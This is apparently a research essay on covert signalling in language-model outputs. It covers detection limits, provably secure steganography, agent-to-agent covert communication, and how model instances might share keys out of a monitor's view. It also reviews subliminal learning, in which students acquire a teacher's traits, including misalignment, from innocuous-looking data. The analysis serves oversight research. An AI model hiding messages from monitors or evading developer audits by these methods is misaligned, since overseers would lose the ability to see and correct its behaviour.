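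*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) lists other exceptions. If the sender secretly picks one of T possible time slots for its transmission, the limit rises from about √n to about √(n log T) bits, though never above order n. Uncertainty about the normal noise level can allow a steady rate. The paper's own result covers the opposite case, in which the warden uses everything it can find out to predict the ordinary signal and subtract it. The square-root law still holds, but the message length is proportional to the variance the warden can't explain. For example, an auditor who records the language of each prompt can account for GPT 5.1's stronger preference for heads in English than in Chinese, which leaves less unexplained variation in which to hide a signal.

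### The objection from distribution testing

So far the auditor has known the code. An auditor who knows only the baseline has to ask the broader question of whether the outputs come from the baseline or from any distribution at least a given distance from it. Computer scientists call this identity testing. They usually measure the distance by total variation distance, written ε, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time is at distance 0.1 from a fair coin.

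A receiver who knows the code knows both of the distributions it has to tell apart, so it needs about 1/ε² samples (Gerber and Polyanskiy, 2022, *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing*). According to *A Survey on Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2020), identity testing takes about √k/ε² samples in the worst case, where k is the number of possible outputs, and no test can do better by more than a constant factor. The extra factor of √k is negligible for a coin, but it is 100 for a prompt with 10,000 possible answers.

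The standard hard case, which Canonne credits to Liam Paninski, shows where the factor comes from. Suppose a model asked for a random four-digit number gives every number from 0000 to 9999 equally often. The sender groups the numbers into 5,000 neighbouring pairs and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which number to favour. It makes the favoured numbers 20% more likely and the others 20% less likely, so the favoured numbers have a combined probability of 60%. For a receiver with the list of favoured numbers, the signal is equivalent to the earlier 60% coin, and about 230 draws are enough.

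The auditor doesn't have the list, and there are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible lists. Until a number appears twice, the draws contain no information about which numbers the sender favours, so the auditor can only count repeats, which is the agreement test again. Two draws are the same number with probability 1 in 10,000 under the baseline, and the signal raises this by 4%. To detect that increase about as reliably as the receiver reads the signal, the auditor needs roughly 10,600 draws, or 46 times as many as the receiver needs. If the sender stops after 1,000 draws, the signal is readable but practically undetectable.

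This gap is real, but it depends on keeping the list of favoured numbers, a 5,000-bit key, secret. An auditor who obtained it would need only as many draws as the receiver. An obscure code would create the same gap only if it came from an enormous set of possibilities. An auditor with 1,000 candidate codes can test them all, and by the same reasoning as in the identity, not knowing which one is right reduces the auditor's evidence by at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. For a shift to 60%, making up that loss takes about 340 extra draws. In practice, the set of candidates could be much larger. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* points out that AI agents can use messages, timings and tool actions as carriers, and that a capable model can change them as it runs.

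The gap also depends on the baseline, and is widest when there are many outputs with about equal probability. Canonne describes a result by Valiant and Valiant that gives the number of samples identity testing needs for each baseline, and some baselines need many fewer than the worst case. If one output has nearly all the probability, about 1/ε samples are enough, because almost any change produces outputs that were previously rare. Language models are often closer to that case than to an ideal random-number generator, because they produce some digits more often than others and many of their tokens are nearly certain.

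High confidence narrows the gap too. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability*, proved that a test with an error probability of at most δ needs a number of samples proportional to

(1/ε²) · [√(k · log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ)]

The number of samples the receiver needs grows with log(1/δ), where δ is the error probability. The part of the auditor's sample requirement that depends on k, the number of possible outputs, grows only with the square root of log(1/δ). With 10,000 possible outputs and an error probability of one in a million, the auditor therefore needs about 28 times as many samples as the receiver, up to a constant factor, rather than about 100 times.

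### Whole texts as outputs

The sender's advantage is largest when each output is a long text. *Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* (2022) shows that if each of L positions has k options, a general test needs at least about k^(L/2)/ε² samples. A text with a hundred positions and two equally likely options at each has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so the test would need at least about 10¹⁵ samples, more than any auditor will ever have. Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar (2025), in *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*, extend identity testing to strings of unlimited length by cutting off the unlikely ones, but the number of samples needed still grows with the number of strings that remain.

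An auditor who can query the model may need far fewer samples. *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (2025) cites two results in which a tester can restrict sampling to any chosen set of outputs, and the number of samples needed depends only on ε, not on the number of outputs. Nobody can sample a language model in quite that way. A tester who can only fix the values at some positions and sample the rest needs a number of samples that grows roughly with the square of the length, which is still far slower than exponential growth. With a language model, an auditor can easily fix the beginning of a text and sample the next token many times, which turns one test with 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes into a series of small ones. This requires live access to the sender while it is still signalling, so it can't be done with a finished log of texts that each appear once.

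Auditors also need a baseline. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that classical detection methods take one as given.

A receiver that has not been given the code has a similar problem. Gerber and Polyanskiy study a tester who knows two distributions only through examples of each and has to decide which one produced a new set of samples. For baselines without large peaks, a receiver needs about k/ε² examples of each distribution beforehand to decide from only about 1/ε² new samples. In the four-digit case that is about a million examples, up to a constant factor. With fewer examples, the receiver needs more new samples. If it has only about √k/ε² examples, it needs about √k/ε² new samples, as many as the auditor needs. The receiver can read the signal from fewer new samples than the auditor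 needs to find it only if it already knows the code or has many examples to learn from.

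## The view that a shared key hides the signal

If the sender and receiver share no secret, the auditor can calculate anything the receiver can. A secret list of favoured numbers gave the receiver of the four-digit signal an advantage, but an auditor could still find that signal by counting repeats. If the secret instead helps determine each individual output, the frequencies can stay exactly at the baseline, and collecting more draws doesn't help the auditor.

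### A coin with a secret list

The simplest case is the earlier example of a fair coin and a secret random list, in which each toss carries one bit to anyone who has the list. In cryptographic terms, the list is a string of key bits, and each output is the XOR of a message bit and a key bit, with heads if the two bits differ and tails if they match.

The key bit differs from the message bit half of the time, whether the message bit is 0 or 1, so the chance of heads is always 50%. The tosses are independent because each has its own key bit. In the identity that divides the evidence, every P_m therefore equals P_0, and the auditor gets no evidence, even if the auditor knows the message and only wants to find out whether the sender sent it.

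The scheme uses up one key bit per toss and works only if the baseline is exactly 50%. On the coin with a 70% baseline, it would lower the share of heads to 50%, and anyone who counted would notice.

### Two definitions of security

Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the auditor's task as a hypothesis test between innocent outputs and outputs with a hidden message. Let P_C be the baseline distribution and P_S the distribution of the sender's outputs as they appear to someone without the key. A scheme is ε-secure if

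D(P_C‖P_S) < ε

and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. Using the XOR scheme on the 70% coin gives a divergence of 0.12 bits per toss. Over 100 tosses this comes to about 12 bits, enough to tell an innocent log from a signalling one at odds of several thousand to one.

Cachin's model assumes that everyone, including the auditor, knows the baseline exactly (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2023, *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*). Perfect security therefore doesn't depend on the auditor having a poor estimate of the baseline, and no statistical test or human reader can do better than guess.

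Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proposed a weaker, computational definition, under which a signal only has to escape tests that someone could actually run. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, state it as follows. For every efficient test A, which outputs 1 if it judges a text to contain a message,

|Pr[A(x_s) = 1] − Pr[A(x_c) = 1]| < negl(λ)

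Here x_s is a text with a hidden message, x_c is an ordinary text, and λ is the security parameter, usually the length of the key. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of λ, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of λ. The adversary can also choose the hidden message, so a scheme can't depend on the auditor not knowing the message.

The weaker definition allows a short key. A pseudorandom function takes a short key and a label, such as the number of the toss, and returns bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. A 128-bit key can therefore replace a secret list of any practical length. But the signal stays hidden only as long as nobody can break the function.

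### Matching messages to tokens

Encryption makes any message look like fair coin tosses, but the outputs of a language model are rarely equally likely. The sender therefore needs a way to match evenly distributed bits to unevenly distributed tokens. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour and the baseline is "blue" with probability 0.5, "green" with 0.25 and "red" with 0.25. The sender takes the next two encrypted bits, which are equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11, and chooses the token from this table of joint probabilities:

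| Encrypted bits | Blue | Green | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 01 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

A receiver who sees "green" or "red" learns both bits. A receiver who sees "blue" learns only that the first bit is 0 and needs the next token to determine the second. On average the receiver learns 1.5 bits, while anyone without the key sees the colours at exactly their usual frequencies.

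Such a table is a coupling, a joint distribution whose row totals match one given distribution and whose column totals match another. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that a method of turning encrypted bits into outputs is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. If the column totals equal the baseline, an outsider sees outputs at their baseline frequencies. Conversely, if an outsider sees outputs at those frequencies, then a table of how often each message goes with each output has the required totals.

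Many couplings have the same totals, and they differ in how much they tell the receiver. A sender could ignore the message and pick colours at random, which is perfectly secure and useless. It could also use only the first bit, sending "blue" for a 0 and tossing a coin between "green" and "red" for a 1, which carries 1 bit. If X is the encrypted message and S the output, the information that gets through is

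I(X;S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X,S)

H(X) is fixed because the encrypted bits are evenly distributed, and H(S) is fixed because the output must follow the baseline. Only the joint entropy H(X,S) can vary, so the best perfectly secure scheme is the one that minimizes it, called the minimum-entropy coupling. In the colour example, H(X) is 2 bits and H(S) is 1.5 bits, for a total of 3.5 bits. The joint entropy is 3.5 bits for the random choice, 2.5 for the one-bit scheme and 2 for the table. Subtracting each from the total gives 0, 1 and 1.5 bits of information.

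The colour probabilities happen to fit two bits exactly. With the 70% coin, a sender who couples one encrypted bit to one toss has to send heads for every 0 and for 40% of the 1s, so the toss carries only 0.40 bits. The toss can carry much more if the sender couples it to a longer stretch of the message. Ten encrypted bits have 1,024 possible values. The sender can assign 716 of them to heads and 307 to tails, and let the last one produce heads 80% of the time. This keeps the total probability of heads at exactly 70%, and the toss carries 0.88 bits, practically all of its entropy. Each successive toss narrows down the possible values further.

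Finding the exact minimum-entropy coupling is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Fast methods can find good approximations, however. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota, Sam and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best guarantee for a fast method is a joint entropy within about 0.53 bits of the minimum. Using an approximation slows the sender somewhat but doesn't reduce secrecy, because its totals are still exact.

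Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested an approximate method on models of text, speech and images. The divergence they measured was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while three earlier methods had divergences many orders of magnitude larger.

### How much a key holder can receive

No coupling can carry more information than the entropy of the output. This caps the 70% coin at 0.88 bits per toss and the colour prompt at 1.5 bits per answer.

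*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) uses the empirical entropy of a particular response, which is −log₂ of its probability, because an average can obscure large differences between responses. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives the same one-word reply 99% of the time and otherwise writes a random string of 10,000 bits. Its average entropy is over 100 bits per response, but 99 responses in 100 have too little entropy to carry a message.

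Recent methods come close to the cap. Yan and Murawaki report using about 100% of the available entropy with no divergence from the model's token probabilities at any step, and hiding up to 1,555 bits per second with the small model GPT-2. Their method treats the message as a position on a line divided among the candidate tokens. Before each token, it shifts that position by a new amount derived from the key. Without the shift, the token probabilities would be slightly wrong and the sender would reuse randomness from token to token.

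Gaure and colleagues measured an average of 1.15 bits per token for Llama 2. At that rate, a fully efficient method would hide a 128-bit encryption key in about 111 tokens, or a long paragraph. Hiding the same key in blocks of 100 tosses took about 4,400 tosses. The view that the channel is slow therefore doesn't apply to a sender and receiver who already share a key and control the sampler.

These rates require the receiver to reproduce the sender's probabilities, which usually means having the same model and prompt. Researchers call such methods white-box. A black-box receiver has the key and the text but not the model's probabilities, and the rates are much lower. For example, Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*, hid the initials "OZ", encoded as 10 bits, in an email of about 150 words written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

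A black-box receiver can work because the key leaves a correlation between the text and the random numbers used to generate it. Suppose a sampler outputs heads whenever the next key-derived number between 0 and 1 is at most 0.7, and tails otherwise. Someone who can recompute those numbers will find that heads always goes with lower numbers than tails, even without knowing that the threshold was 0.7. An unrelated text would show no such pattern. If a message bit also helps to determine the numbers, the receiver can recompute them for a 0 and for a 1 and see which set fits the text better. One toss is never conclusive, so the receiver needs many tokens for each bit.

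### One answer and many answers

Perfect security for one output does not guarantee security for a series of outputs. This matters for frequencies because they can only be measured over a series.

Suppose a sampler uses the same key-derived number every time it receives the coin prompt. If the key is random, the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the first answer has exactly a 70% chance of being heads. But if the number is 0.42, every answer will be heads. A normal model would give 100 heads in a row about three times in 10¹⁶, so the auditor can detect the signal just by repeating the prompt.

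Research on watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify output as AI-generated, has names for the two standards. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) defines a scheme as distortion-free if a single response has the same distribution as a response from the original model. A scheme is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the watermarked model from the original after any number of adaptive queries, where the tester can base each prompt on earlier answers. The paper gives the example of an image watermark that makes a model produce only excellent pictures of dogs, where no single picture would reveal the watermark.

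*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) points out that every undetectable scheme is distortion-free. But a scheme can be distortion-free and still be detectable, which is how the paper classifies a well-known watermark by Kuditipudi and colleagues. It also classifies a watermark by Scott Aaronson as detectable. Christ and colleagues understand Aaronson's guarantee to hold only if no two outputs share a stretch of text of a certain length, and an auditor can easily produce such overlaps by repeating prompts.

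Reusing a key is also dangerous when the messages differ. Suppose a sender uses the same 1,000 key bits to hide two English messages in two runs of fair coin tosses. Each run looks fair on its own, but the key cancels out when the auditor compares them, so the tosses match exactly where the message bits match. In the standard 8-bit encoding, every English letter begins with a 0, so at least every eighth toss matches. Even if the other bits agree only half the time, the runs will match in about 562 places instead of the 500 expected by chance, a difference of four standard deviations.

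The solution is to give each response its own random numbers, by feeding the pseudorandom function a label that never repeats and that the receiver also knows. A counter would work, but someone has to keep track of it. Christ and colleagues avoid the need for a counter by using the opening of each response as the label. Their sampler makes truly random choices until the text has accumulated λ bits of empirical entropy, and that text becomes the opening. When λ is 128, the chance that any two of a million responses share an opening is about 1 in 10²⁷. The receiver finds the label by trying openings of different lengths until one reveals the signal.

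This solution needs long responses. At 1.15 bits per token, an opening with 128 bits of entropy takes about 111 tokens. Zamir's extension, which hides messages rather than a watermark, needs about as much text again to mark where the opening ends, so the receiver can find it. A 150-word email would probably end before the message began. Zamir's email example doesn't need this extra text because he implemented only the version that is secure for a single query.

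The solution can't work for the coin prompt, because one toss never accumulates 128 bits. Christ and colleagues prove that this limit is general. If a scheme marks responses with an empirical entropy of at most t bits, an auditor can detect it with a number of queries that grows exponentially with t. For a coin toss t is less than 2, so a few repetitions may be enough. The secret list for the fair coin avoids this limit only because it uses a new key bit for each toss, so both sides must know which toss they are on. A model that answers the same prompt in separate calls, with no memory or counter, doesn't know which toss it is on.

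### Why a short key gives only computational security

Even the best scheme with a short key leaves evidence that an auditor with unlimited computing power could find. Christ and colleagues prove this for any watermark that its key holder can reliably recognise. The auditor collects responses from the suspected model and from a clean copy, then tests them with every possible key. If the suspected model is watermarked, testing with the true key will detect a watermark in many of its responses, whereas practically no key will detect one in many of the clean copy's responses.

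The auditor doesn't need many responses, because the number required grows only in proportion to the length of the key. For a 128-bit key and a watermark that is always present, the constants in the proof give about 1,300 responses from each model. But there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible keys, and a computer that tested a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. As with the secret list of favoured four-digit numbers, the log contains enough evidence but the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Counting repeats solved that problem for the list, but it doesn't work here.

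One exception is a key so long that the sender never reuses any part of it. The coin with a secret list uses such a key and remains perfectly secure against an auditor with unlimited computing power, but 10,000 tosses need 10,000 key bits. The proof also assumes that the receiver can tell a message from noise. A sender could hide truly random bits without leaving evidence for any key, but the receiver would find an equally plausible string in an ordinary log and could not tell whether anyone had sent one.

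### Faster reading without the model

In Zamir's scheme, the sender and receiver see the same text, so the sender always knows what the receiver has decoded. If the receiver has misread a bit, the sender can transmit a "backspace" and try again. *Feedback Coding Enables Inference-Time Covert Agentic Communication* (Guo, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea. In its scheme, the receiver keeps a probability for every possible message and updates it after each token. The sender can calculate the same probabilities, so it chooses each signal to distinguish between the messages that are still likely. When one message is much more likely than the rest, the sender uses the next tokens to confirm or reject it. Easy messages therefore take fewer tokens than difficult ones.

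Guo and colleagues hid 8-bit messages in continuations of news articles, with 1,000 trials for each of three open models. They compared the results with ArcMark, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, which always used 50 tokens:

| Model | Average tokens, new method | Messages misread, new method | Messages misread, ArcMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.1 | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 45.8 | 0.1% | 10.5% |
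| Mistral-7B | 49.7 | 0% | 16.8% |

The other black-box methods in the comparison misread more than half of the messages.

The new method carries about 0.17 bits per token, and less in conversation. In one experiment, two agents chatted casually while secretly playing tic-tac-toe, chess or Go, with one move hidden in each message. They exchanged between 0.04 and 0.10 hidden bits per token, roughly 2% to 5% of the text's entropy, which was 1.2 to 2.0 bits per token. Phi-4 completed an average of 9.3 out of ten tic-tac-toe moves per conversation, and the receiver misread 0.2% of them. Qwen3, whose text was more predictable, completed only 1.6 Go moves, and the receiver misread 9% of those. Another language model judged pairs of conversations without knowing which had hidden moves, and showed no consistent preference for the ordinary ones.

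The security proof covers an auditor who can query the system repeatedly and choose the hidden messages. It limits the auditor's chance of detecting a signal to the chance of breaking the pseudorandom function, plus a negligible chance that two sessions get the same label and a term for numerical error. Guo and colleagues also measured the divergence from the unmodified model and found less than 10⁻⁵ bits per token. That measurement alone would allow up to 10 bits of evidence over a million tokens, so the claim of secrecy depends on the proof.

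The method requires the sender and receiver to share a secret 128-bit seed in advance. The sender must control the sampler and see the model's token probabilities. Both sides must see a public label that changes with every session, and the receiver must know how the model divides text into tokens. The text must also arrive unedited. Guo and colleagues assume that no adversary deletes or paraphrases any of it, so the results don't apply to a system that rewrites outputs before passing them on.

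### The model is not the sampler

All of these schemes change how the software picks tokens without changing the model, so the natural sender is whoever runs the sampler. Guo and colleagues have in mind people who control the sampler and use language models to hide their own messages.

A model that doesn't control the sampler would have to push the probability of the token it needs close to 1. This would lose much of the protection, because the security proofs cover the text, not the probabilities behind it. An auditor who could read the logits would see a choice between two tokens that was normally 70% to 30% become nearly certain.

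A model would also have more difficulty hiding the signal from repeated sampling. The sampler of Christ and colleagues tracks where a response begins. If an auditor supplies the first half of a response as part of the prompt, the software treats it as prompt and starts again with fresh randomness. A model receives only a sequence of tokens, in which an opening supplied by the auditor looks the same as one the model has just written. It would compute the same label from the same opening and make the same next token more likely each time, so an auditor could fix the opening, sample the next token repeatedly and notice the missing variation.

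An AI agent that can run programs could instead run a small open model with a modified sampler and pass off that model's text as its own. This would solve the technical problem, but the code and the key would appear in the agent's log unless it ran the program somewhere the developer couldn't see.

### Where two instances could get a key

The sender and receiver must also have a secret that the auditor lacks. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues assume that they have already shared a key over a secure channel. Sharing a key is a small difficulty for two people but the main one for two instances of the same model, particularly if the auditor is the developer.

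Two instances might derive the same key from their shared weights without exchanging it, but the developer has the weights too. Under the formal definitions, the key is therefore not secret from the developer, who can compute anything an instance can by running another copy.

A developer can have a model's weights without knowing what is in them. Christ and colleagues mention earlier work that used cryptography to plant undetectable backdoors in neural networks, which suggests that inspection can fail even when the inspector has the whole network. But the developer may not need to find the key. They can use a third copy of the model as the receiver and check whether it responds differently to the suspicious text than to a paraphrase. This test would work only if the copy's behaviour showed that it had read a hidden signal.

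The instances could instead receive a key in their context, for example from a shared file or an earlier message. That would hide the signal from an outside reviewer who saw only the final outputs, but not from an operator who also logged the inputs.

Cryptography also offers ways to communicate without agreeing on a secret in advance. In a key exchange, each party picks a private random number and sends the other a value computed from it. Each then combines its own number with the value it received, and both get the same key. An eavesdropper who saw both values can't feasibly work out the key. Guo and colleagues cite a study in which agents without a shared secret used key exchange to communicate covertly. *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, by Backes and Cachin, gives a formal model of a related approach in which the sender needs only the receiver's public key. The paper shows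 that any scheme secure under its definition is also a secure public-key cryptosystem, so the sender and receiver have to carry out full public-key cryptography.

Key exchange still requires each party to keep its random number private, and it is unclear where a model instance could keep one. An instance retains only its context between calls, and its internal state within a call is determined by the weights, the context and the tokens drawn so far. A developer who records all of these can recompute anything the instance might use as a secret, and one who also keeps the sampler's seeds can rerun the draws. The developer might not know which part of the state served as the private number, but finding it is again a problem of interpretation, not the mathematical problem that protects two people with separate computers.

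How well a shared key hides a signal therefore depends on who the auditor is. It can hide the signal very well from an outside monitor who reads only transcripts, and Guo and colleagues conclude that such monitoring has a structural blind spot. The theory does not establish that two instances have the same protection from a developer who has the weights, the contexts and the random numbers.

A signal that is undetectable without the key also can't measurably change a model later trained on the outputs, provided the training procedure has no key, as is normally the case. Zhao and colleagues note that an undetectable watermark can't reduce any efficiently computable measure of quality, since that measure would then serve as a test for the watermark. Similarly, if a model trained on keyed outputs behaved measurably differently from one trained on ordinary outputs, then training a model and measuring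 its behaviour would be an efficient way to detect the signal, which contradicts the assumption that it is undetectable. The argument fails if the new model starts from weights that already contain the key, or if the outputs differ from the baseline in some way that the sender never encrypted.

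## The view that training passes traits on unplanned

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data. This depends on differences from the baseline that nobody designed or encrypted.

### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a model a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's request) saying that it loved owls. This model, the teacher, then wrote lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384", and a filter discarded every answer that broke a strict number format. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the owl instruction. They then asked the student in many different ways what its favourite animal was.

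With GPT-4.1, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students of a teacher with no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. This control is necessary because training on thousands of number lists might change a model's answers about animals regardless of the lists' source. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data and every student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

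The effect also occurred with computer code and with written-out reasoning about maths problems. One teacher was misaligned, or inclined to give harmful answers. Cloud and colleagues kept only its reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked harmless, yet the student became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Number lists from a misaligned teacher had the same effect, even without numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers read many examples and asked language models to classify them, but neither method reliably revealed the traits.

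The transfer depends on which model does the learning. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to a shared starting checkpoint. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), gives the condition as a teacher and student with the same or "behaviourally matched" base models. If the numbers had a general connection with owls, any capable student should have learned it. The failure across models suggests that the connection is specific to one particular network. Traits are therefore likely to pass to a later fine-tuning run that starts from the same base model, but much less likely to pass to a successor built on a new one.

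### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. (Strictly, the step can't move the student away from the teacher, since it may have no effect at all.)

The core of the proof is short. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For a given prompt, the Jacobian J lists how much each output changes when each weight changes, so the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

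Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. If the teacher acquired its trait through a training step on some task, Δ points in the direction that most quickly improves the teacher's performance on that task. Any movement by the student that overlaps with Δ improves the student's performance on the same task, even if the student has never seen the task.

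The argument holds only if both models have the same J, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) attributes the effect to this shared Jacobian. Suppose a network has only two weights, u and v, and its liking for owls is u + v while its output on a number prompt is 2u. Training the teacher to like owls raises both weights by 0.1, which raises its liking by 0.2 and, as a side effect, its number output by 0.2. A student that learns to match the number output raises u by 0.1, so its own liking for owls rises by 0.1, half as much as the teacher's. If the student's liking for owls were instead v − u, the same training would lower it by 0.1. If the number output were u − v, the teacher's training would not change that output, and the student would learn nothing.

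Language-model students usually train on sampled tokens rather than raw outputs, but the argument still holds on average. For a small Δ, the expected overlap per sample is about 2ηD, where D is the KL divergence, in nats, of the teacher's outputs from the baseline. The pull towards the teacher is therefore proportional to the evidence per sample that an auditor who knows both distributions would have. A single sample may pull the student in almost any direction, and the shared pull towards the teacher emerges only when the effects of thousands of samples add up.

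*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local result that holds near the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee the direction of later steps. A larger change in the teacher makes the signal stronger at first but can also reduce the fraction of the change that the student recovers. The proof also concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas the owl teacher has ordinary weights and an unusual prompt.

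Sharing a starting point may not be necessary. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student learned to classify digits from outputs unrelated to digit classes, on inputs that contained no digits. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, used the same kind of task and found that the effect did not require closely matched starting weights. It depended on whether the two networks had compatible output heads, the final layers that turn internal features into outputs.

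### Entangled numbers and divergent choices

Researchers have proposed several explanations for what the theorem leaves unexplained in real language models. One of them, from Amir Zur and colleagues, is token entanglement. A language model computes the scores for more than a hundred thousand tokens from an internal vector of a few thousand numbers, so it can't adjust every score independently. In an example from Nief and colleagues, raising the score of "owl" may also raise that of "087". The teacher would then write "087" slightly too often, and a student that learned to write "087" more often would also become more likely to say "owl".

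Several findings count against this as a full explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Simon Schrodi and colleagues in which the effect persisted after the researchers excluded entangled tokens from the training data. The paper also points out that a student with a subliminal preference for cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. If training had simply made the word "cat" more likely, the word should appear in answers to that question too.

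Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested entanglement against other predictors of transfer. They took sets of 30 related traits, such as colours or cities, and measured how much training on each teacher's outputs raised the probability of all 30 answers. Across twelve settings, three measures based on entanglement correlated with the results at −0.13 to 0.44. A simpler measure, how similarly two traits shifted the frequencies of the numbers, correlated at 0.28 to 0.72. The broad pattern of frequencies thus predicts transfer better than a few special tokens do.

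Schrodi and colleagues proposed a different explanation, based on divergence tokens. Teachers with different traits would write the same next digit at most positions in a list, and only the few positions where they would differ distinguish a teacher that prefers owls from one that prefers cats. According to Nief and colleagues, masking those positions during training eliminates the effect. This is strong evidence about where the signal is, but it doesn't explain how a choice between two digits becomes a preference for owls.

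A teacher can pass on a preference without choosing its tokens at random. When Nief and colleagues varied the teacher's temperature, the preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely token. At that setting, a repeated prompt would always get the same answer, so the signal would lie in how answers vary across thousands of different prompts. The preference for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures, perhaps because it shifted the teacher's probabilities too little to change the most likely token at the relevant positions.

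### A steering vector in the numbers

Blank and colleagues propose an explanation for how the trait passes from the numbers to the student. Each layer of a model produces a list of internal values, called activations, as the model processes text. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can push the model's behaviour in a particular direction. In their account, the instruction to love owls acts much like a steering vector, and the student learns to imitate the steering.

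The vector makes the model talk about owls and also shifts its choice of numbers in ways that are meaningless and specific to that model. Filtering removes the talk of owls but leaves the shifted number choices. The student reproduces those choices by learning something close to the original vector, so it also acquires the preference for owls.

To test this, Blank and colleagues measured how the trait prompt changed the teacher's activations on average. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the students picked up almost none of the trait, even though the prompt was still there. When they removed the prompt and added the direction instead, the students acquired the trait. Training shifted the students' average activations in much the same direction, and cancelling that change removed over half of the trait-related behaviour.

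The account also predicts which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues compared how well a vector could make an untrained model prefer the animal with how strongly students acquired the preference, and found a correlation of 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector did not produce the preference and students did not acquire it. Students also learned random vectors, but these had no recognisable meaning, so no trait appeared. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, which explains why transfer depends on a shared base model. Vectors from the OLMo model made numbers written by a Qwen model harder to predict.

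In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) independently support the idea that accidental connections carry the signal. They added random noise to a model's weights, which should create additional meaningless links between traits and numbers, and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise made the transfer substantially stronger.

The steering account is the best supported of these explanations, and it fits with divergence tokens, which show where the signal is in the data. But Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector doesn't reproduce the whole effect in Qwen. They also found that transfer required Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight, but had no principled explanation for why. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, did get transfer with plain gradient descent, using a steered teacher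 and much larger learning rates.

### Whether low-rank training causes the effect

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W₀, the result is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can have. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of this method. In their experiments the effect was weak at very low and very high ranks, peaked in between (at rank 8 for cats and 64 for owls), and disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of traits under full fine-tuning.

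Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, replied that the comparison was unfair. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank, although with their scaling the best rate depends on the rank. When Feng tuned it separately, low ranks transferred the trait well from 10,000 examples. High ranks and full fine-tuning still failed, but this changed with more data:

| Experiment | Source of the teacher's trait | Training examples | Transfer under full fine-tuning |
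|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | System prompt | 10,000 | No |
| Blank and colleagues | System prompt | 10,000 | No |
| Feng | System prompt | 10,000 | No |
| Feng | System prompt | Up to 1 million | Yes |
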